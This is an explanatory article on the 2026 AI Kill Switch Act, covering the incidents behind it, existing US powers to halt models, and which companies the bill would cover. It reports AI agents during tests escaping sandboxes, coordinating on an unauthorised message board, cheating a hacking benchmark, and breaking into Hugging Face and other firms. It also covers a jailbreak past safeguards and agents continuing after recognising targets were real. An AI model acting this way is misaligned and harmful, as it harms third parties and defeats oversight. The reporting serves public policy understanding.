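# The AI Kill Switch Act: the 2026 US bill to let Homeland Security slow or shut down AI models

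## The bill and the incidents that prompted it

The AI Kill Switch Act is a US House bill that would require the largest artificial intelligence companies to maintain a way to shut down their own models. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order them to use it after certain kinds of incident. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. As of early December 2026, it is in the House Homeland Security Committee.

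The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would add one section, 2220F, to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. The section would require a company to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. The company would also have to report a serious incident to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of it. If the Secretary determined that such an incident had occurred, he or she could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. Defying an order could cost the company as much as $20 million a day.

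H.R. 9917 was introduced on 23 July, according to the official record of the U.S. House of Representatives, and Politico broke the news that day in *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Articles about a "kill switch bill" kept appearing through August, and they concern the same bill. So do two op-eds on Lieu's website: the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), dated 6 August, and Lieu's *AI is already too powerful* (2026), dated 14 August.

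### Some terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Few companies can afford to build one. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights, and running the trained model to get outputs is called inference. Stopping inference doesn't delete the weights, so anyone with a copy and enough hardware can start the model again. The best-known American companies keep their weights on servers they control and sell access to the models, but anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model.

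An agent is a model with access to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that works through a task in many steps without a person approving each one. A company can run thousands of copies of one model at once, each as a separate agent with its own task. Developers limit what an agent can access by putting it in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer whose contents are supposed to stay inside. One use of sandboxes is red-teaming, which the bill defines as structured testing in a controlled environment that simulates real-world conditions and uses adversarial methods to find a system's flaws. Testers often switch off a model's usual safeguards for this work to find out the worst it could do.

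DHS is the federal department whose responsibilities include border security and disaster response. The Secretary would exercise nearly all of the bill's powers through the Director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the department's cyber defence arm.

A House bill goes first to a committee, which may amend it, send it to the full House or, as happens with most bills, take no action. If the House passes it, the Senate must pass the same text before the president can sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Bills that have not become law lapse when the two-year Congress ends. The current Congress, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027. If the bill has not become law by then, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

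### OpenAI's models inside Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's production systems while taking a test.

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures hacking ability. Each task asks an agent to find a weakness in software and exploit it to retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag", as proof. Some tasks may have no known solution. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), none of OpenAI's models had produced a correct answer for 198 of the tasks. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards, in sandboxes without direct internet access. The agents could reach an internal service for installing software packages, and that service was connected to the internet.

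Two models were involved. An internal research model with no public name did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for working with other agents, and never meant to release it. It was comparable in scale to the second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, running in a test configuration without its commercial safeguards.

Two months earlier, in May, agents in training runs had begun leaving notes for one another in the package service, creating a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. By 26 May some agents had also used the service to reach the internet, and around then an internal team saw examples of both behaviours. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop, according to OpenAI's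 technical report. A week later the agents' traffic knocked the package service offline. OpenAI repaired it, incidentally wiping the message board, and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

By the next day agents had rebuilt the board and were back on the internet. Several inferred that Hugging Face might host the answers to ExploitGym. On 10 July one agent found 14 publicly exposed Hugging Face user credentials and posted them for the others. On 11 July agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers for the first time, and in under 13 hours they went from one foothold to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. By the end they had run code on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts and messaging platform.

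Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over roughly four and a half days, from early on 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, all apparently connected with the test or a related one, according to the summary that the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

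Both companies' early statements understated the number of agents involved. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated with OpenAI's cooperation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used the message board. Roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), and the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

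The break-in did not raise the agents' scores. Greenblatt notes that they had found a universal way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours, and that most already had the correct flag for their task. But some had read the benchmark's published paper and code, and had learned that the scoring could also check whether an agent had exploited the intended weakness. Word spread on the message board that a flag alone might not count, so the agents kept trying for days to get past a check that OpenAI's version of the scoring did not include.

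Copies of the model did not all behave alike. OpenAI published extracts from the agents' written reasoning in which some found the message board, described the activity as unethical and declined to join. Another agent paused, reasoning that it had no permission to attack a real company, then continued after a fellow agent posted "GO".

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion, through a monitoring system that uses language models to sift security alerts. Its staff closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines and told law enforcement. When the company disclosed the attack on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it knew that the attacker was an autonomous AI system but did not know whose it was. Its investigators had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they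 contained real attack code. The investigators then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run themselves.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July and was about a different problem. Agents that were still running had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They compared findings with Hugging Face and realised that both companies were probably investigating the same incident.

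OpenAI halted the active ExploitGym runs soon after looking into the alert, reported all work on that family of models shut down by 23 July, and stopped the remaining training and inference connected with the main model on 25 July. On 29 July it found one more saved version in use and shut that down too. Nothing in this chronology suggests that OpenAI was unable to shut its models down, but for twelve days after the agents got back online, the people who could have done so did not know they needed to. The company had monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

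OpenAI disclosed all this in stages. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" involving GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it added that the second model was a research prototype never intended for release, and that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services. It did not disclose the May notes and the June alert until its full report of 26 August, in which it conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. When Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, they were relying on the July account, which described a sudden escape and did not mention the two months that led up to it.

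### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement prompted its competitors to check their own records. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 test runs and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. In each incident, a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems during a hacking exercise. The models had internet access without having escaped, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside testing company that built the exercises, had left the test machines connected. The instructions told Claude that the machines were offline.

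The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, recognised that the company was real, and continued. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, where 15 real systems installed it within about an hour, and used credentials from one of them to get into a security firm. An unreleased research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. The two victims Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything.

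Anthropic at first judged these cases closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, since Claude had been working from a false premise. By September it had changed its mind. In a longer assessment, it disclosed a fourth incident, from January, and called the models' behaviour misaligned. It said they had explained away good evidence that they were on the real internet and had been reckless in pursuing the task. Anthropic had re-run Mythos 5 from points in the original record, after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model had originally shown restraint, but when Anthropic tested it with the same method, it kept going in most of its re-runs.

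Meta's case, which it confirmed on 5 August, had the same origin. A spokesperson for Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue", according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). OpenAI later disclosed that its models had also reached the internet through a misconfiguration at Irregular. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. The testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions.

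Google had known since July that its Gemini model had broken into three companies, but did not disclose this until September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. In one case the model guessed passwords, and in the other two it used credentials it had found in a public repository. Google, as quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), said it had kept quiet because Gemini had done no harm and had ended each intrusion when it found that the company was real.

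OpenAI's case remains the outlier because its agents worked together to break through a barrier meant to contain them. Anthropic's incidents each involved single copies of a model that met no such barrier. All of these events took place during tests, and the bill excludes conduct during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it is unclear whether it would have covered any of them.

### The sponsors' reasons

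These incidents only partly prompted the bill. Anthropic, Meta and Google made their disclosures after 23 July, and even the Hugging Face break-in came too late to have inspired the text. The copy on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of 1:07 p.m. on 13 July, about three hours after the last action that Hugging Face recovered and eight days before OpenAI identified its models as responsible. The break-in gave the sponsors an occasion for the bill and their best example. The idea more likely came from an event in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls in a way that took two Anthropic models offline. The sponsors cite that episode alongside the break-in.

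Their press release, the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), blames the break-in on GPT-5.6 Sol alone, but OpenAI's later account does not support that. In the release, Moran says that AI should keep advancing and that stewardship means people stay able to control what they build. Lieu argued more fully in August that the model that attacked Hugging Face had no malice and "was just trying to finish its homework", which he said should worry people more. He gave the example of a boy sent out with $4 for milk that now costs $5, who comes home without milk rather than robbing a bank. Lieu wrote that an AI agent fixed on its goal has no such common sense, and that a sandbox built to contain one has already failed. He also asked what would happen if somebody gave such a model bad intentions.

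Lieu's claim that advanced models "will stop at nothing to complete a task" is too strong, since some of OpenAI's agents refused to take part and Gemini stopped three times. The concern is still valid, because with 1,200 copies running, a few dozen refusals would not have protected Hugging Face.

Lieu also draws a comparison with product safety. Regulators can order contaminated food off the shelves and recall defective cars, and factories and subways have emergency stops. The comparison fits a model on the market better than an unreleased prototype, such as the one that did most of the harm in July.

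According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, current law does not require developers of the most powerful models to keep a working ability to intervene when a model behaves dangerously. OpenAI had that ability in July and has since tightened its rules. After the most severe alerts, its responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. But OpenAI adopted that rule voluntarily. If Lieu's office is right about the law, OpenAI could drop the rule at any time, and a competitor could release an equally capable model without any means of stopping it.

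## What the government can already do to halt an AI model

Six weeks before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, the federal government forced Anthropic to take two of the world's most capable AI models offline. It used export-control law, which governs what Americans may send abroad, and Anthropic complied within hours. The sponsors see the episode as a reason for a new law, while others conclude that the government already has the power it needs.

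### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and was available only to a small group of approved partners for defensive work.

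By 12 June the government had learned of a report from researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

At 5:21 that Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to export or transfer the two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

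Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses such letters to tell one company, privately, that it needs a licence to export something it could previously export freely. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS had sent these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but had never sent one that covered every foreigner in the world.

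The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick gave that risk as the reason for the order, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, but did not explain what those users might do with the models.

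The order applied only to foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that it gave users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow and said that recalling models on such grounds would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. Anthropic later tested eight other models, most of them older or weaker, and all eight could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but Lutnick's letter contained no technical findings to counter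 it.

Lutnick lifted the order in stages. On 26 June he allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. More than 100 US institutions regained access, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026), while Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

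By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but refused more harmless coding requests. It had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. DW reported that Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the controls if Anthropic broke those commitments or circumstances changed.

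### Why an export rule cut off Americans

Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Blocking users abroad would therefore not have been enough. Access by a French engineer working in Chicago, or by a foreign student using a university's account, could also have put Anthropic in breach. Anthropic had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people without knowing their citizenship, and faced criminal penalties for a mistake. The letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company had no other quick way to be sure of complying.

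It is doubtful that the law allowed this. A person who uses a model remotely sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that all three are still on the agency's website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. This suggests that BIS did not already have that power. Gizmodo reported that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, thought the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all".

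One argument in Commerce's favor is that access to a model starts to look like a transfer of the technology if foreign laboratories can copy the model's abilities through distillation. In distillation, a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points to a precedent against this argument. The deemed-export rule exempts the version of a program that computers run, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

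A better argument is that some of the model's outputs are themselves controlled technology. Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which might include instructions for a cyberattack. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) considers the government's legal framework at least plausible on its face. But dangerous answers to some questions would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not separate them from the rest, and the two sides disagreed about whether the filters could.

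Legion LegalTech, a US customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal judge in Washington on 23 June to throw out the order, arguing that no statute authorised it. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. The order had worked because Anthropic complied immediately, before any judge had considered whether the company had to.

When the sponsors announced their bill, they said that Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law". Lieu later called that law a "blunt trade instrument" with no defined risk thresholds and no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. He is right about the thresholds but overstates the lack of options. On 26 June, Commerce let selected institutions use one model while keeping the other offline. Still, Commerce could only control who had access. A licence requirement cannot make a company slow a model down or disconnect it from the internet.

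It also cannot make a company stop running a model for its own purposes. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on OpenAI's systems, in OpenAI's tests. A letter like Lutnick's could have barred the company's foreign employees from working with the agents, possibly including people OpenAI needed to contain the incident, but it would not have required the American staff to switch anything off.

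Lieu had also objected to the procedure. On 18 June he and three other House members sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The members asked what evidence Commerce had and whether other models could do the same things. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that, in their reading, the 2018 act requires before the department labels something an emerging technology.

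Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. He said is-informed letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from other departments (S&P Global, 2026). His explanation does not answer the members' question about the 2018 act.

### Emergency powers and the courts

Lawyers were looking for other ways to stop a model well before June. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) ranks legal powers by how useful they would be, and places the Defense Production Act, export controls and emergency economic powers among the most promising. But it covers oversight in general, including reporting and testing, and these laws are less suited to the narrower task of halting a model.

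The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most US sanctions, lets the president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The Treasury has already used the act to bar companies from providing some cloud services to Russia, so an order against foreign use of an AI model is conceivable. An order against American use is much harder to justify, and a model that malfunctions in a Californian data centre is not obviously a foreign threat.

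The act also exempts "informational materials", such as books, films and news, that cross borders, under a provision known as the Berman Amendment. Legion argued that this exemption covers a model's answers. The courts are another obstacle. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that the administration had imposed under emergency powers, and Legion cited the principle that Congress must clearly authorise major executive actions.

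The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and covers purely domestic business. It lets the president require companies to put defence contracts first and lets the government allocate scarce goods, if the president judges this necessary for national defence. To control general distribution in the civilian market, the president must also find that the material is scarce and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met. It is hard to describe software as scarce when a company can copy it at will.

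President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make AI developers report on their training runs and safety tests, and the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic in early 2026 in a dispute over military use of Claude. Lawfare notes that the act's drafters had steel mills and tank factories in mind. They wanted to make companies produce things, and an order to stop producing would do the opposite. A company can also resist an order for something it does not already make, according to Courthouse News. The act's most recent extension ran only to 30 September 2026, so Congress would have to renew it again for the government to use it after that date.

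Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to an off switch. Subsection (c) allows the government to close radio stations and certain other transmitting devices once the president has proclaimed a war, a threat of war or another national emergency. Subsection (d) extends this to wire communications, but only in a war or under threat of one. Neither subsection mentions computing, so the government would have to argue that a data centre is a communications facility. Closing one would also cut off all its other customers. The Institute for Law & AI puts subsection (c) among its less promising options.

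The government could also ask a judge for an injunction. The Federal Trade Commission can do this when it has reason to believe that a company is breaking, or is about to break, the consumer protection laws the commission enforces. The judge then weighs the commission's chances of winning and the public interest. An injunction could plainly be used against an American company with a model on American servers, and a judge can act within days or even hours in an emergency. But the commission needs a violation. A company might have committed one if it misled customers about its safeguards, but not necessarily if its unreleased model escaped from a test, however dangerous the model was. Officials would also have to know about the problem, and OpenAI itself took more than a week to notice that its agents had broken into another company.

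### The June executive order

The Trump administration's policy on new models is voluntary for developers. It comes from the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order the president signed on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter. The order directed agencies to design a framework under which developers may give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before release. Officials and the developer can then choose "trusted partners" to receive it early.

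The order gives nobody the power to stop a release. It expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements for AI models, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. A White House official said that agencies had finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, but the text was not public on 6 August, according to an op-ed on Lieu's website.

In practice, companies may find it hard to refuse. On 26 June another developer limited the launch of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread if its developer stayed outside the voluntary process, and that the industry now understood this. The export letter gives officials a way to punish companies that don't take part.

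Still, early review would have done little about this summer's incidents. Anthropic tested Fable 5 with the government before launch and received approval to release it, a person close to the company told Reuters. But Commerce blocked the model three days after launch. The OpenAI prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face would not have had a pre-release review, because OpenAI did not intend to release it.

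### Whether a new power is needed

No existing power was written to make a company halt a dangerous model in the United States. Export controls and sanctions depend on a foreign user or a foreign threat, the Defense Production Act is meant to get goods produced, and an injunction requires a violation of some other law. None of them requires a company to maintain a working way to shut its model down. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, five Democratic senators asked the administration on 3 August which legal authorities it intended to use to restrict AI models, and by what standards.

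Kessler has given the clearest official version of the view that existing powers are enough. At the July hearing, Kessler expected the government to write more rules on releasing frontier models, but did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security". The June order shows how much officials can do without a new statute. One letter took two Anthropic products off the market in an evening and brought the company into negotiations, and Anthropic changed its safeguards within three weeks. The lawyer Marcus Burnside expected a due process challenge but warned businesses that "the government now knows the tool works".

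The order worked on a company that wanted to stay on good terms with Washington. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the Pentagon had already blacklisted it. The blacklisting led some observers to suspect a political motive for the order. Anthropic negotiated. A company with less to lose could have kept its models running for Americans, or asked a court to suspend the order on the grounds that Legion raised.

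Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Martijn Rasser (2026), a former technology executive at a Washington policy group, proposes a narrow emergency power with written findings, strict time limits and court review. He would pair it with an independent agency to check claims like Amazon's, because a clear legal power is of little use to officials who cannot tell a minor jailbreak from a serious one. The AI Kill Switch Act would create a broadly similar power but no such agency.

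## Which companies and models the bill would cover

Unlike Lutnick's letter, which applied to one company, the AI Kill Switch Act would apply to every company that passes two financial tests, one for the technology and one for the business that runs it. Neither test depends on what a model can do.

### The two definitions

The text before the U.S. House of Representatives defines a covered technology as an AI system whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at the prevailing US market price of cloud computing. The Secretary of Homeland Security would calculate that figure, regardless of what the company actually paid. Google, for example, trains its models on its own chips in its own data centres, but the Secretary would price the work as if Google had rented the machines.

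The definition leaves DHS some choices. "Developed" is broader than "trained" and could include abandoned experiments and the later training that turns a raw model into a product. The bill also does not specify which date's computing prices apply. At $2.50 an hour, a model that took 50 million chip-hours to develop would cost $125 million in computing and count as a covered technology. If the market price later fell to $1.80, the same work would cost $90 million, and the model would no longer be covered unless DHS kept using the old price.

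A covered entity must meet three conditions. It must operate a covered technology or a system that incorporates one. It must make the technology available to third parties through a programmatic interface (a channel through which other companies' software can send requests to a model), a hosted service or something similar. And it must have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts towards the total, so a business could not avoid coverage by splitting its sales among subsidiaries. An affiliate is any entity that controls the company, that the company controls, or that shares its controlling owner.

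The bill's text applies to operators, although the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu describes it as applying to "developers of the most powerful AI systems". The definition would exclude a laboratory that built a model and licensed it to another firm to run, but it could cover the firm running it. Monique Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, told TechTarget in *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that covering operators makes the bill broader than the state AI safety laws, many of which concern only frontier models. In her reading, it targets model developers and the first layer of companies that build systems on those developers' models. An ordinary business that uses a product containing ChatGPT would earn far less than $500 million in revenue from the model.

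The bill also exempts any entity that runs or offers a covered technology "for personal, academic, or non-commercial utilization only". The word "only" means the exemption does not cover a company that offers a free chatbot alongside a paid one. At the default thresholds the exemption has almost no effect, because a university or hobbyist will not have $500 million in AI revenue. It would matter if DHS lowered the revenue threshold, because DHS cannot change the exemption when it rewrites the definitions.

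### Four cases

A model that OpenAI sold throughout 2025 is the easiest to judge. The company's revenue that year was $13.07 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). A single model that brought in 4% of that would have passed the revenue test for 2026. OpenAI does not publish the computing cost of each model, but it spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025 and paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for that purpose, so its main models very probably cost at least $100 million each.

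The bill would not cover a new laboratory immediately, however capable its model, because coverage depends on revenue in the previous calendar year. If a laboratory released its first model on 1 March 2027 and sold $300 million worth of access a month, it would earn $3 billion by the end of the year. But because it had no revenue in 2026, the bill would not apply to it until 1 January 2028, ten months after the release.

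Open-weight models raise a harder problem because the revenue test applies to each business separately. Suppose a developer uses $300 million of computing to train one, publishes the weights, and earns $40 million a year from its own hosted version. Twenty other companies download the model and earn $30 million each by running it for customers. The model is a covered technology and generates $640 million a year, but none of the 21 businesses earns enough to be a covered entity. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile for investors, notes that American hosting companies such as Fireworks already sell access to Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026.

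A developer that only published weights and ran no service would probably fall outside the definition, whatever it earned, because it would not be operating the model. A download is also unlikely to count as a "similar mechanism" to an interface or a hosted service, since both give continuing access that the provider can withdraw. A host that reached $500 million would become a covered entity, but it could switch off only its own copies.

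The fourth case is a cloud company that resells another firm's model. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Sacra puts Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.2 billion, so the three marketplaces would have handled around $16 billion of it. A cloud company that handled 3% of those sales would be close to the threshold, if the full sale price counts as its revenue.

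A cloud company that resells another company's model may not be covered. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic books the full amount customers pay through cloud companies, including the cloud company's share. Suppose customers spend $2 billion on Claude through one marketplace and the cloud company keeps a fifth. The cloud company would easily meet the bill's revenue threshold if its revenue "from such technology" is the full $2 billion, but not if it is only the $400 million commission. The bill has no rule for dividing revenue between a seller and a reseller, and it does not stop DHS from counting the same sale for both. The reseller must also "operate" the model. A cloud company whose own staff and servers run the model plausibly does, but one that only handles the billing does not.

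Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic, but that does not make them its affiliates, because the bill defines affiliates by control. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that its strategic business partners are the main holders of a class of shares that generally carries no votes. Anthropic's own revenue is enough for it to qualify. For a small laboratory, though, having a controlling owner rather than just a large investor could determine whether the bill applies, because the owner's revenue from the same technology would count.

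### One model or a whole family

Press accounts differ on whether the $500 million has to come from one model or can come from several. The answer greatly affects which companies the bill would cover, because AI companies replace their models every few months. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* describes companies that earn the money "from a model", while a news article on Congressman Ted Lieu's website refers to companies that earn it "from those systems".

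The wording slightly favours the narrower reading. An entity must operate "a covered technology", offer "such technology" to others and earn the revenue "from such technology", which suggests that a single system must meet all three conditions. But "technology" can easily mean a whole line of products, and federal law generally treats singular words in statutes as including the plural unless the context indicates otherwise.

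Under the narrower reading, the bill would usually not cover the newest models. Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had earned nothing in 2025, so it could not have made Anthropic a covered entity at any point in 2026. It might have done so in 2027, but by November 2026 Anthropic was already selling a successor, Fable 5.1, whose revenue would have been counted from zero. A model released in October that earned $100 million a month would have earned $300 million by the end of December. That would be too little to make its developer a covered entity the following year, when the model might earn $1.2 billion.

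Pooling revenue across models removes the problem for established companies. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). If at least about 11% of that came from models above the cost line, Anthropic would have been a covered entity throughout 2026. Pooling also fits the bill's purpose much better, since a shutdown requirement that skipped each company's latest model would make little sense. It is easier to apply too, because subscription revenue is hard to divide among the several models a subscriber may use in a day. Subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

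It is also unclear what counts as one model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so treating them as two technologies would count the same computing cost twice and split the revenue. But if shared origins make them one technology, a successor that Anthropic made by training the same model further might be part of it too. DHS could settle all this in its first rule.

### Models that nobody can buy yet

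The OpenAI prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face had no customers. Whether the bill would cover such a model depends on how the two definitions interact.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes covered systems as "those offered to third parties", which would exclude the unreleased prototype. The bill's text gives this reading some support. Each condition in the definition of a covered entity refers to "such technology", so one could argue that a company is covered only with respect to the technology it sells. The required controls also include the ability to cut off users, and an unreleased model has no users outside the company.

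The reading that covers unreleased prototypes is stronger. The bill defines a covered technology only by its computing cost, and puts the conditions about release, customers and revenue in the definition of the company. Once OpenAI qualifies through a model it sells, it has to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", and an expensive prototype on its own servers fits those words. OpenAI described the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it probably passed the cost test. The July break-in might still not have counted as an incident, because the bill separately excludes structured testing.

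Either way, the bill would not cover a company with no large commercial product. A laboratory could spend $5 billion on a model, use it only for its own research and never become a covered entity, because it would have no outside users or revenue. If it later began selling access, the bill would still not apply to it until the following January. The most capable model in the country could therefore be outside the bill's reach, although the companies that can now afford to build one generally have products to sell.

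### Which companies would qualify now

If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, DHS would have to issue its first rules by the end of March 2027, and revenue from 2026 would count. OpenAI and Anthropic would both far exceed the $500 million threshold. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in that amount roughly every three days. According to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, which is $500 million in less than four days. Annualised revenue is a projection, whereas the bill counts what a company earned in the calendar year, but any plausible correction would still leave OpenAI far above the threshold.

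Google would almost certainly qualify as well. Its Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August, and it sells Claude through its cloud business. Amazon and Microsoft probably would too, because they host other companies' models, unless DHS counted only their commissions and those were small.

It is less clear whether the bill would cover Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI. Both have built large models, but whether they meet the revenue test depends on how much of their revenue DHS would attribute to those models. If Meta used a covered model to choose advertisements, DHS would have to decide how much of the advertising income came from the model. xAI has agreements to supply Anthropic with up to $84.5 billion of computing capacity through 2029, but income from renting out chips may not count as income from an AI system.

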